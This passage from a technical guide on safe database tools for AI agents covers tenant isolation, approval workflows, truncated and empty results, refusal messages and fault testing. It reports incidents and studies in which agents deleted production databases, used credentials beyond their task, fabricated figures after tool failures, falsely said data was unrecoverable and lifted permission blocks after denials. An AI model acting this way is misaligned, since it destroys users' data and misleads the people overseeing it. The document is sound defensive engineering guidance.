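An agent can also run a suitable tool on the wrong database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 wiped the production database of a small website in July. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database schemas, to compare two versions of the schema. The comparison requires a spare database, which Prisma empties first, but the agent gave Prisma the address of the production database. The reset affected all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data.

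Antipov's report relies on a single Reddit post by the site's developer, so the details are unconfirmed. If they are correct, the agent ran a command whose name suggests it only reads data, but one argument made it destructive.

A similar case is better documented because the developer, Alexey Grigorev, published his own account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases. He forgot to supply the file that records what already exists, and the agent went ahead without it and created duplicates. When he uploaded the file, the agent used it to remove everything it described, including a database with two and a half years of records, along with its snapshots. Amazon restored the data within about a day. HotHardware's *Claude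 AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that another agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in a single call.

A tool that can empty a database should require proof that the database is disposable, such as a marker table that the firm creates only in test databases. If the marker is missing, the tool stops. A list of production addresses to avoid would fail open for any new production database. Keeping production credentials out of the agent's environment is safer still.

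### Narrow tools or one general tool

A developer can avoid classifying SQL by building tools that don't accept it. For example, a tool called `count_failed_orders` might accept only a month, so the caller can't use it to update the database. The tool's name then accurately describes every call on the approval screen and in the log.

Laravel, the company behind the web framework of the same name, built a customer-support agent this way, with one tool for each kind of query. By the time the agent had about a dozen tools, it had begun to invent parameters and choose the wrong tool, such as the invoice tool for a question about a subscription. The tool descriptions took up a large part of the prompt, and the agent still failed on reasonable questions that no tool covered. Laravel gives no error rates, so its account doesn't show how many tools are too many.

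Laravel then replaced the dozen tools with a single one that accepts a table, columns and filters instead of SQL. Ordinary code checks the table, columns and operators against lists of permitted values and builds the query. The underlying library can also build delete queries, but the tool never uses that feature, so the model cannot request one. Laravel also recommends using a read-only database user.

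This design makes some questions harder to answer. Laravel's tool worked well for simple lookups in five tables but is poorly suited to joins and totals. If a user asked how many orders had failed, such a tool would return the orders themselves, up to a size limit, and the model would have to count them. Laravel advises starting with narrow tools and switching to the structured tool if new questions require a new tool every week.

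For the firm with 200 tenants, narrow tools make sense for the most common questions and a structured tool for the rest. Its own analysts may need general SQL, which they can use through a read-only role. An agent that picks the wrong read tool gives the user a wrong answer or an error, but picking a write tool by mistake can change data, so the agent that answers questions should have no write tools.

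Leaving write tools out of an agent's toolset is much more reliable than instructing the agent not to use them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models on 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using forbidden tools. When the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt, the models still called forbidden tools in 4% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. The rates would probably be lower for ordinary requests. A proxy that hid the forbidden tools from the models prevented all unauthorised calls and added less than 2 milliseconds to each request.

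### A separate path for writes

Customers may have good reason to want failed orders cleared. The firm can let the agent propose such a change and have other software carry it out:

1. The agent calls a tool with a filter and a new status for the matching orders. The tool saves the proposal and changes no orders.
2. Ordinary code runs the filter as a read within the user's tenant. It saves the IDs of the 130 orders and shows the user how many there are, a sample of them, and the old and new status.
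3. A person with the authority to change orders approves the saved list. The software takes the approval from that person's signed-in session, so the model cannot supply it.
4. A separate service, with its own database role, changes the orders on the list. If any of them has changed in the meantime, it cancels the whole operation and prepares a new preview.

The final step could look like this:

```sql
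BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.tenant_id = '17';
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cleared'
WHERE status = 'failed'
  AND id IN (SELECT order_id FROM proposal_rows
             WHERE proposal_id = 88);
-- 130 rows changed: COMMIT
-- any other number: ROLLBACK
```

The writing role needs its own tenant policy on the orders table. If the firm forgets to create one, row security hides every order from the role, so the update changes 0 rows and the service rolls it back.

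The preview also lets the user catch a misunderstanding. "Clear them" could mean marking the orders as dealt with, cancelling them or deleting them, and the user can see which one the agent chose before anything happens.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a similar division of work for data from a European train-control system. The model reads data and proposes edits through logged tools, but it cannot write the authoritative rules or files. Other software checks them, and people review the rules.

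The database should also enforce the rules that changes must obey. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) examined SQL that models wrote after receiving such rules as text. The models added more checks, but these varied widely and didn't reliably enforce the rules when several programs wrote at once. Only one of 60 attempts used PostgreSQL's general solution, which is to make simultaneous transactions behave as if they ran one after another and retry any that conflict. If the firm forbids clearing an order with an open refund, it should build that rule into the database so that it applies to every program that writes there.

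### People who approve without reading

A preview doesn't help if the person approving it doesn't read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, for example because users had approved everything in advance to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports concern files, and people rarely report uneventful sessions, so these counts don't show how often approval would fail for a database.

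The number of approvals is a poor measure of how much people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A firm should therefore not stop asking for approval because a user has approved the last 50 changes. The study suggests showing whether an action is recoverable and requiring extra confirmation if it isn't. For the orders, the screen could state that the firm can restore the old status within 30 days.

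More approval prompts don't necessarily make a system safer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that fatigue may make each additional prompt less effective. A firm can ask less often by requiring approval only for changes that matter. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can read and edit a user's project files without asking. They must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. By the same reasoning, a database agent's reads need no approval if its role cannot write, and its proposed changes should never reach the tables that record permissions.

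An agent can also split a large change into many small ones. If it proposes to clear the 130 orders one at a time, each preview shows a single order and looks harmless. The service should add up the changes proposed in a session and show the running total on every approval screen.

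## Reporting results that are incomplete or empty

A read-only role keeps the agent from damaging the orders table, but the agent can still report a wrong figure from it. Even with the right tenant, a current schema description and a correct query, rows can be lost between the database and the answer.

### Where rows go missing

| Where the cut happens | What happens |
|---|---|
| The query | The model or the tool adds `LIMIT 100` |
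| The tool's row cap | The query matches 130 rows and the tool passes on 100 |
| A cap on characters or tokens | The tool turns the rows into text and cuts the text at a fixed length, perhaps in the middle of a row |
| A timeout | The tool stops reading and returns the rows it has so far |
| Paging | The tool returns the first page and the agent never asks for the next |
| The model's context | In a long conversation, the program around the model drops earlier results to make room |

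These caps keep large results from filling the model's context. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) first ran a text-to-SQL experiment with a limit of 1,000 rows, then lowered it to 50 because results that filled the context made one setup look 11 times as expensive as the others. *DualSQL* (2026) returns at most 10 rows to the model.

The limits in the next table come from three sources. *TurnCost* (2026) studies coding agents' logs, *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines seven agent frameworks, and dbbat's *mcp* (2026) documents a server that gives agents access to databases.

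| Software | Limit | Does the model learn of the cut? |
|---|---|---|
| dbbat | 200 rows by default, 1,000 at most | Yes, from a `truncated` field and the cap applied |
| SWE-agent, for coding | 100,000 characters by default | Logs from SWE-agent and a second system contain markers, usually with advice |
| langchain-core | 500 characters, keeping the beginning | Not covered by the survey |
| smolagents | 20,000 characters, removing the middle | Not covered by the survey |

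Cutting text from a tool result can do more damage than capping the number of rows. Sehgal and colleagues measured such cuts in their own agent, which looks for faults in records of a Linux system's activity. Over 720 runs, the program around the model cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context. The tools returned JSON, and every cut result became invalid JSON. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but another list later in the same text reached it in only 4.7%.

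### A total from 100 of 130 orders

Tenant 17's 130 failed orders are worth $13,000 in total, or $100 each on average. A user asks for the number of failed orders and their average value. The agent lists the orders, largest first, and the tool returns 100 of them, worth $12,000. The agent reports 100 failed orders averaging $120.

With a different sort order, the average would be wrong in the other direction. Suppose the 30 largest orders are worth $6,000 and the 30 smallest $1,000:

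| Rows returned | Count | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 130 | $13,000 | $100 |
| 100 largest | 100 | $12,000 | $120 |
| 100 smallest | 100 | $7,000 | $70 |

The count and the total are too low either way, but the average can be too high or too low. If the query doesn't specify an order, the database may return any 100 rows, and the average may change from one day to the next. The error can also grow when someone reuses the figure. A manager who knows that 130 orders failed and multiplies by the reported average of $120 gets $15,600, which is 20% too high.

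### Whether agents notice

An early study, *Tools Fail* (2024), gave models a calculator that returned wrong answers without an error message. The models accepted its answers too readily, though warnings in the prompt helped.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models in 1,920 runs of 24 multi-step tasks. In most runs, one tool call either returned an explicit error or succeeded with a plausible but false result, such as a changed number or a list with an item missing. The models treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of cases and the false results in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs in which the call had succeeded normally, so some of the 58.8% may not reflect real detection. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Kraishan also tested two of the models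 with an instruction to check every result, but their detection of false results barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

None of those six models is among today's strongest, but stronger ones sometimes make the same mistake. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated office tasks. Many of the search tools return at most five results, and their descriptions state the limit. In one failed task, a model received five calendar events and answered as if there were no others. Such failures are now rare, since the best model completed 98% of the tasks. Some counting tasks, however, were impossible until the researchers raised one tool's limit from five results to 200, because no other tool could list everyone's tasks.

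*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited an agent's access to 15 biological databases. The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a result might be truncated. The audit used test cases chosen to expose suspected faults, so its 91 confirmed failures don't give a failure rate.

What the tool reports makes a large difference. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for values it could get only from a tool, and made every tool reply unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value the reply didn't support or invented a reason for not giving one.

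| Tool reply | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Error or timeout, reported as an error | 0% |
| Truncated, reported as a success | 3.5% |
| Empty, reported as a success | 8.1% |
| Out of date, reported as a success | 18.6% |
| Value blacked out, reported as a success | 45.3% |

The 3.5% figure is probably too optimistic for the orders example. In that test, the reply broke off before the requested value, so the model could detect that something was missing, whereas a list of 100 complete orders gives no sign that any are missing.

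Sethi and colleagues then required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded. This reduced dishonest answers across all failure types from 14.10% to 0.87%. The test contained no usable replies, so it doesn't show how often the model would wrongly reject one.

### Detecting a cut and refusing to total

A tool can prevent the error in the orders example in four steps.

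**1. Compute in the database.** Counts, sums and averages should come from SQL:

```sql
SELECT count(*), sum(amount), avg(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE tenant_id = 17
  AND status = 'failed'
  AND created_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND created_at <  '2026-10-01';
```

The reply is one row, with the values 130, 13,000 and 100, so a row cap doesn't affect it. A `LIMIT 100` at the end of the query wouldn't either, because the database applies it after counting. The same limit inside a subquery is dangerous, because the database then counts at most 100 orders.

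A tool can detect when a row cap has cut off a result by trying to fetch one row more than the cap. If the cap is 100, the tool tries to read 101 rows. If it gets 101, it discards the last one and records that the result is incomplete. If it gets 100 or fewer, it has every row the query returns. If it asked for only 100, it couldn't tell a complete result of 100 rows from one that was cut off. This method doesn't detect a limit that the model wrote into the query, so a parser has to check for that as well.

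**3. Return a completeness flag with the rows.** The reply could begin like this:

```json
{
  "complete": false,
  "rows_returned": 100,
  "row_cap": 100,
  "sorted_by": "amount, largest first",
  "advice": "Do not total these rows. Use count, sum or avg in SQL."
}
```

Hansen, in *AI database agents need result contracts, not just rows*, suggests similar fields, along with the query's timeout status and the age of the data. The flag should come before the rows because a later character limit usually cuts off the end of the text. If the flag is missing, the application should treat the result as incomplete.

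The advice is worth including. *TurnCost* examined logs containing 518 truncated outputs, of which 468 came with advice and 50 had only a marker. The agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of the cases with advice and 44.0% of those with only a marker. The comparison is observational, and the marker-only group is small.

**4. Refusing totals from a flagged result.** The model can still add up the 100 amounts itself, so the flag alone doesn't prevent the error. The application can require the agent to submit each figure with the ID of the result it came from. Ordinary code then accepts the figure only if it appears in a result marked complete. It would reject the $120 average, because no complete result contains that number. However, the agent must run another query for every sum or percentage, even one it could work out correctly.

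When a tool has to shorten text, it should drop whole rows. Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 recorded results and found that cutting at a fixed length broke every oversized result, while cutting between rows broke none. Some systems instead save the full output to a file and show the model a preview. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared the two approaches for a chemistry simulator. With the file, agents computed the right value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. Row-level security would also not apply to a file of orders.

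*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) tells agents to keep requesting pages of results until a page is empty or contains fewer items than the page limit. This rule fails if the server lowers the limit without reporting it. An agent that asks for 500 rows per page and gets 100 would conclude that it had reached the end. dbbat avoids this by returning the limit it applied.

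### When a partial answer is enough

An agent can answer some questions from an incomplete result. If a user asks for a few examples of failed orders, 100 are plenty. If the user asks for the ten largest, the first ten rows are a complete answer if the database sorted the orders by amount before truncating the result. The agent can report that an order failed after seeing one such row, but it needs a complete result to report that none did.

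A partial result is enough to state a lower bound, such as "at least 100 orders failed", but not to calculate an average, rank customers by total spending or carry out an action meant for every failed order.

The label should state how many rows the user is seeing, how the system selected them and what is missing. For example, it could read, "These are the 100 largest failed orders in September, worth $12,000. There are others, so this is not the total." The application should add the label itself, because models rarely qualify the figures they pass on. Among 5,111 responses that Sethi and colleagues classified, only one gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

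### What an empty result can mean

If the query returns no rows, tenant 17 may have had no failed orders. But a filter may also have excluded them, for example because the firm changed its status values. Or the tenant setting may be missing, so that row-level security hides every row, or the tool may be connected to a test database. Totals need the same care, because when nothing matches, `count` returns a row containing 0 and `sum` returns a row containing NULL.

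Agents often accept an empty result without checking whether the query was correct. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked about faults at a factory's bonding station. The agent made up an identifier for the station, the query returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality was excellent. In a later test with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

Text-to-SQL researchers disagree about whether an empty result means the query is wrong. *MCI-SQL* (2026) treats it as a sign that the filter is too strict and has the model try again, for example with "0040" in place of "40". *Memo-SQL* (2026) objects that correct queries often return nothing. An empty result is a reason to investigate, but not to keep changing the query until rows appear. *Post-SQLFix* (2026) looks for another column where the same value matches some rows, and doesn't claim that the new query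 reflects what the user meant. In the orders table, it could replace `status` with `payment_status`, repeating the mistaken repair that produced a count of 210.

A safer tool checks its own connection before it runs the model's query:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.tenant_id = '17';
SELECT environment FROM deployment;   -- expected: production
SELECT tenant_id FROM tenant_marker;  -- expected: 17
-- the model's query runs here
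COMMIT;
```

The firm creates both small tables for these checks. `deployment` names the environment, and `tenant_marker` has one row per tenant and the same kind of policy as the orders table. If the second check returns no row, the tenant setting is missing, and if it returns all 200 rows, the policy isn't working. The tool refuses the query in either case. The marker table has its own policy, so this check doesn't prove that the orders table's policy works.

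If both checks pass and the result is still empty, the tool can remove the model's filters one at a time:

| Filters, within tenant 17 | Orders | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| September, status "failed" | 0 | |
| September | 2,400 | The status filter excluded every order |

The tool then lists the statuses that occur in those 2,400 orders. If they include "payment_failed", which is missing from the model's description, the agent should not report zero. If the description includes every status listed, zero is probably right.

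The tool should run these checks itself and return only the conclusion. In *SilentProbe*, a model that got no results dropped its filter and received a count of more than 42 million. A model can easily report a count like that as if the filter still applied.

All of these queries must run under the same database role and tenant setting as the original query. A role with broader access could count the rows the policy hid, but reporting "0 visible, 41 hidden" would reveal information about other tenants. For the same reason, if a user at tenant 17 asks for an order that belongs to tenant 18, the reply should be the same as for an order that doesn't exist. dbbat applies this principle to whole databases by returning the same error message whether a database doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to use it.

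A blank reply can also mean that no query ran. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a flight-search agent whose search never started, although it should have returned 74 flights. Asked for cheap flights, the model made up two, and when the user raised the price limit, it made up three more. When code passed the rows straight to the user instead, the user could see that the table was empty. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends replacing blank output with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)". A database tool can be more specific: "The query ran on tenant 17's orders and matched no rows."

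### Results from a delayed copy

Many firms send an agent's queries to a replica, a copy of the database that receives changes from the original, so that a slow query doesn't hold up customers. The replica can fall behind. Suppose one order a minute has been failing at tenant 17, and at 15:00 a manager asks how many failed in the past hour. The replica is 40 minutes behind, so it contains only the first 20 of the 60 failures. The query finishes normally, no cap applies, and the agent reports 20.

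PostgreSQL can report when the latest transaction applied by the replica was committed on the original, but if the database has few writes, that time may be old even when the replica is up to date. A heartbeat is more reliable. A program writes the current time to a small table in the original database every few seconds, and the tool reads that table on the replica. In the example, the tool would read 14:20.

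The tool can then compare the heartbeat with the period in the question. The hour the manager asked about ended at 15:00, so the agent should either query the original database or answer only for the part it has data for: "20 orders failed between 14:00 and 14:20. Later figures are not available yet." For a question about September asked in October, a delay of 40 minutes rarely matters, although somebody may have changed an order's status during those 40 minutes. If the tool can't read the heartbeat, it should refuse questions about recent events.

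A delay also causes trouble after a write. If a user approves clearing 130 orders and then asks for a new count, the replica may still return 130, and the agent may propose the same change again. To avoid this, the tool can run the new count on the original database, or wait until the replica's heartbeat is later than the change.

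## Telling the agent no, and what it does next

When a tool refuses to run a query, the refusal goes back to the model as text, and the model chooses its next step from there. Suppose a user at tenant 17 asks how many orders failed last month, but the server has lost the tenant and the tool refuses. The agent might do any of the following:

| Next step | In the orders example | Result |
|---|---|---|
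| Ask the user | "Which company are you with?" | The user can type any number, so the reply must not set the tenant |
| Narrow the query | It counts one day instead of the month | The tool refuses again, because the tenant is still missing |
| Retry unchanged | It sends the same query again | This helps only if the server has recovered the tenant in the meantime |
| Answer from memory | It repeats an older count or makes one up | The user gets a figure that no current query supports |
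| Look for another route | It sends the query through the company-wide reporting tool | "26,000 orders failed" |
| Stop | It tells the user that it did not run the query | The user can report the fault |

A refusal protects the data only if the agent has no other route to it. The wording of the refusal affects what the agent does next.

### What to put in a refusal message

A bare "permission denied" is a poor refusal for a missing tenant. The user does have permission to see the count, so the message is misleading. The model may conclude that its query touched a forbidden table and rewrite it, or that the tool's account is too weak and try another tool. A more useful message would look like this:

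```json
{
  "query_run": false,
  "kind": "missing_tenant",
  "missing": "The signed-in session has no tenant.",
  "supplied_by": "The sign-in system only, not the user or the model.",
  "retry_can_help": false,
  "next_step": "Tell the user that no query ran. Do not use another tool.",
  "reference": "R-4821"
}
```

The `query_run` field prevents the model from treating the refusal as a count of 0. The `supplied_by` field is meant to keep the model from taking a tenant number from the conversation. The reference lets an engineer find the full details in the log.

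Whether retrying can help depends on the kind of failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes four kinds. A dropped connection is transient, so the agent can repeat the call if that is safe. An invalid argument is fixable, so the agent should correct it. A denial is unrecoverable, so the agent should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, are ambiguous because the right response depends on the context.

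General advice on errors can be wrong for denials. Adobe's guidance on tool errors suggests telling users to correct a parameter, select another resource or try again later. Selecting another resource makes sense when a document is missing, but an agent given that advice after a denial for a missing tenant might turn to the reporting tool instead.

### How MCP returns a refusal

MCP distinguishes protocol errors from tool errors, which have `isError` set to true. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tool errors include failed calls to other systems, invalid input and breaches of business rules, and the client should pass them to the model. Passing on protocol errors, such as an unknown tool or a malformed request, is optional.

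The Model Context Protocol specification describes tool errors as feedback that helps a model correct itself and retry with different parameters. The protocol moved input-validation errors into this category so that models could fix their own mistakes without human help. That works well for a badly formatted date, but a model can't legitimately supply a missing tenant by changing the parameters. `isError` is true in both cases, so the developer has to make clear in the error message whether the model can fix the problem itself.

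The message should go into the result's text, which is the only thing the model has to work with, according to the Model Context Protocol developer documentation. The server can also return the same fields as structured data, so the application around the model can read `retry_can_help` and enforce it. The TypeScript developer kit doesn't check the structure of error results against the tool's declared format, so the developer has to test refusals separately.

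### How much a refusal may reveal

The developer should assume that the user will see every word of a refusal, because the model can repeat it. The TypeScript kit makes leaks easy because when a tool throws an exception, the kit passes the exception's message to the model as text. With a database tool, that message may contain table names or even data. For example, when PostgreSQL fails to convert a text value to a number, its error message quotes the value. If a query rewriter has added the tenant filter, the database may attempt the conversion before it applies the filter, so the quoted value may belong to another tenant.

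Suggestions in a tool's replies can leak data too. In a sample from the same documentation, a tool that cannot find a note returns the IDs of all existing notes so that the model can pick the right one. That is fine for a personal notebook, but in the orders database the same pattern could give tenant 17 a list of every tenant's order numbers.

The amount of detail should depend on what the user is already allowed to know. "The session has no tenant" reveals nothing about anyone's data, so the message can be specific. A customer should get the same reply for a forbidden table as for one that doesn't exist, as with another tenant's orders. The firm's own administrators can receive the fuller refusal that Magebit's tool gives, which includes the table and the setting to change. For everyone else, those details belong in the log, under the reference number. With less detail, customers' agents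 will recover from fewer errors by themselves.

### What agents do after a denial

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how agents respond when a tool fails. The researchers built a sandbox with real files, small databases and a local web server, made selected tool calls fail, and compared the agents' answers with known correct ones. Four models completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the prompt told the agent to report unavailable data and never make up a value.

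| What the tool returned | Right answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure | Fabricated, with honesty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6% |
| Sign-in required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 7% |
| Partial data, usually with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 40% |

"Honest failure" includes runs where the agent gave no answer. An explicit denial was much safer than partial data, but 15% of denials still led to a fabricated answer. The honesty prompt more than halved that rate but didn't help with partial data, probably because the agent hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

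A further test makes the result for denials look less reassuring. In the main experiment, the sandbox prevented agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers allowed this on the same 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4, the only one of the four models they describe as a reasoning model, increased its share of right answers from 9.7% to 81.9%. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Kaynar and colleagues count these as successful recoveries, which is reasonable in a test of recovery, but on a production database, an agent that gives itself access after a denial has bypassed the check. The agents' honesty in the main experiment therefore depended partly on being unable to lift the block.

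Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. They ran each task on two open models, with and without a note added as a new message after the failed call. The note repeated the call and its error, and stated that neither retrying nor changing the arguments could fix the problem.

| | Qwen3-8B, no note | Qwen3-32B, no note | Both models, with note |
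|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reported the problem | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Runs that wrote a made-up result file | 33% | 50% | 0% |

The last column covers only 12 runs, so the zero doesn't mean the note always works. But the placement of a refusal also mattered in larger tests. When Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the conversation and put the note in the user's original message, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 cases, even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again." When the note came in a new message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. An application can add such a message itself when it receives a refusal.

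The tool should report the kind of failure, because other software often cannot determine it from the error text. In one benchmark, Woo and colleagues' rules attached the correct guidance to only 29.8% of explicit errors and the wrong guidance to 3.9%. A client given the exact kind of each error had a completion rate 17 to 19 percentage points higher on tasks with such errors.

None of the models in these two studies is among today's strongest, and neither study tested a denial caused by a missing tenant, so the percentages don't reliably predict how a particular production agent will behave.

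### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. The founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. He writes that he was using Cursor, a coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential mismatch. It deleted a storage volume to fix the mismatch, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

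To do this it needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had stored the token there for adding and removing web domains, but it also permitted deletions. The agent sent one request to Railway, which deleted the volume with the production data and, as far as Crane could see, its backups. He restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers spent that Saturday serving renters whose bookings were missing.

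Railway published its own version. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms much of Crane's account but disagrees on some points:

| Point | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| One request deleted a production volume | Crane and Railway | Established |
| Railway's programming interface deleted it at once, with no way to undo it | Crane and Railway | Established |
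| The token came from the user's machine and had far more access than its job needed | Crane and Railway | Established |
| Railway offered no narrower tokens | Crane | Disputed: Railway says it did, but admits the choice wasn't obvious |
| The backups were gone | Crane, a day after the deletion | Railway says they only looked unavailable, and that it also keeps copies elsewhere |
| A credential mismatch started it, and the deletion took nine seconds | Crane | Plausible, but Railway's post confirms neither |
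| The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's reply when Crane asked why | Weak |

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway both confirmed the data was recovered. Each also had a reason to blame someone else, since Crane had lost his customers' bookings and contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product.

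Much of the attention went to the agent's explanation, in which it listed the rules it had broken and admitted that it had guessed. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to take details from the chatbot with a grain of salt. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text of the conversation, which includes its rules, its earlier actions and an angry question. It can produce a believable confession from that material whether or not the confession describes what led to the action. A log can show whether some parts are true, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, but not whether it "guessed".

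### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets users build software by instructing an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, had been using it for nine days to build an application around a database of business contacts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted the database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reports that he also said the agent made up reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible.

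The deletion is well supported, but the empty query results that many retellings say made the agent panic are unconfirmed. Nolan (2025), writing in *Fortune*, attributes that detail to the agent, which gave it when questioned after the deletion. "Panic" is also the agent's own word. None of the news reports cited here includes a log of the queries. If the detail is accurate, the case would be a good example of a silent block, in which the agent got no rows, took that for a fault and did something drastic.

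The wording of the question may also have shaped the agent's answer. Lemkin's question, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, already stated what the agent confessed to: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?"

At least one of the agent's statements was false. It told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data. After an incident, people should therefore check backups and logs themselves before acting on anything the agent tells them.

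Both cases involved coding agents, which can run commands and read files. An agent whose only tool counts a tenant's orders could not have searched for a token. But many firms connect coding agents to databases, and a query agent has similar freedom if it has a general SQL tool and a powerful account.

### Making a refusal hold

The agent should not be able to read any credentials it doesn't need. If a file on its machine contains the reporting role's password and the agent can run commands, it can respond to a missing-tenant refusal by connecting under that role. The MCP server should hold the database password, on a machine or account whose files the agent cannot read. Any token the agent must be able to read should be short-lived and limited to one job. Crane didn't know what his token could do until the agent used it. A developer can find out beforehand by signing in as the agent's operating-system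 account and trying every credential that the account can read.

The agent should also have only one path to the database, so that a refusal on that path is final. At Railway, deletions made from the dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, but deletions made through the API were immediate, so the delay did not protect a customer whose agent used the API. Railway has since applied the delay to both. For the orders database, the tenant check belongs in the database itself or in a server that every query passes through. MCP allows a server to offer different tools depending on the caller's authorization, so the server need not offer the reporting tool to a customer's agent.

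Code should limit retries, because a model may keep trying. Some frameworks retry by default, and Google's Reflect-and-Retry plugin, which Woo and colleagues describe, repeats a failed tool call up to three times. That is reasonable for a dropped connection on a read query. For a denial, the limit should be zero. The limit has to count every attempt to answer the same request, since an agent that changes one word of its SQL each time never sends the same query twice. (The earlier rule about rebuilding a query after a schema error still applies within the limit.)

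When a write times out, the database may have completed it before the connection broke, so if the agent repeats it, the change may happen twice. Developers can prevent this with an idempotency key, a code that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Models don't always use these keys properly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two related models chose correctly every time. Since a label can change the outcome this much, the service that carries out approved writes should manage the key.

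After a denial, the server should put the request into a stop state that the model cannot clear:

```text
for every database call:
  if this request is stopped:     return the saved refusal
  if the session has no tenant:   stop the request, log it, refuse
  if the retry limit is reached:  stop the request, log it, refuse
  otherwise:                      run the query
```

Trusted code can clear the stop when the sign-in system supplies a tenant; otherwise a person has to clear it. The server should attach the stop to the user's session as well as the conversation, or the agent could get around it by starting a new conversation or handing the task to a second agent. A stop for a missing tenant has to cover every query in the session, but a stop for one forbidden table can leave the others available so that the user can still ask different questions.

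Finally, the user needs to know that the query did not run. The application can write this answer itself from the refusal's fields:

> I could not count your failed orders because the system could not confirm which company you belong to. I did not run the query, so there may be failed orders. You can sign in again or contact support with reference R-4821.

If the model writes the answer, code should check it before the user sees it. Kaynar and colleagues first had a second model judge whether answers were fabricated, but of the 118 answers it rejected, 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. They then used code to check whether the main figures in an answer appeared in any tool output or followed from the rows. They kept a model only to supervise the agent after errors and to check whether the answer addressed the question. Across all types of fault, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. After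 a refusal the check can be simpler, because no query has run, so any order count in the answer is unsupported. The application should block the count even if it came from earlier in the conversation, unless the agent labels it with the time of the earlier query.

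## Testing that the system fails closed

Once the firm has built these checks, someone has to decide whether the agent may answer real customers. Ordinary questions are a poor test, because usually the tenant is set, the schema description is current and most checks have nothing to stop. The tester therefore has to deliberately break one part of the system and see how the rest responds, which engineers call fault injection.

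### Running the faults

The tester needs a copy of the system with the same roles, policies, connection pool and tools as the live one, but with invented data. Each fault then takes four steps:

1. Send a sound request and confirm that the answer is right.
2. Introduce one fault and confirm that it took effect.
3. Send the faulty request and record what reaches the database and the user.
4. Remove the fault and send the sound request again, to check that the system recovers.

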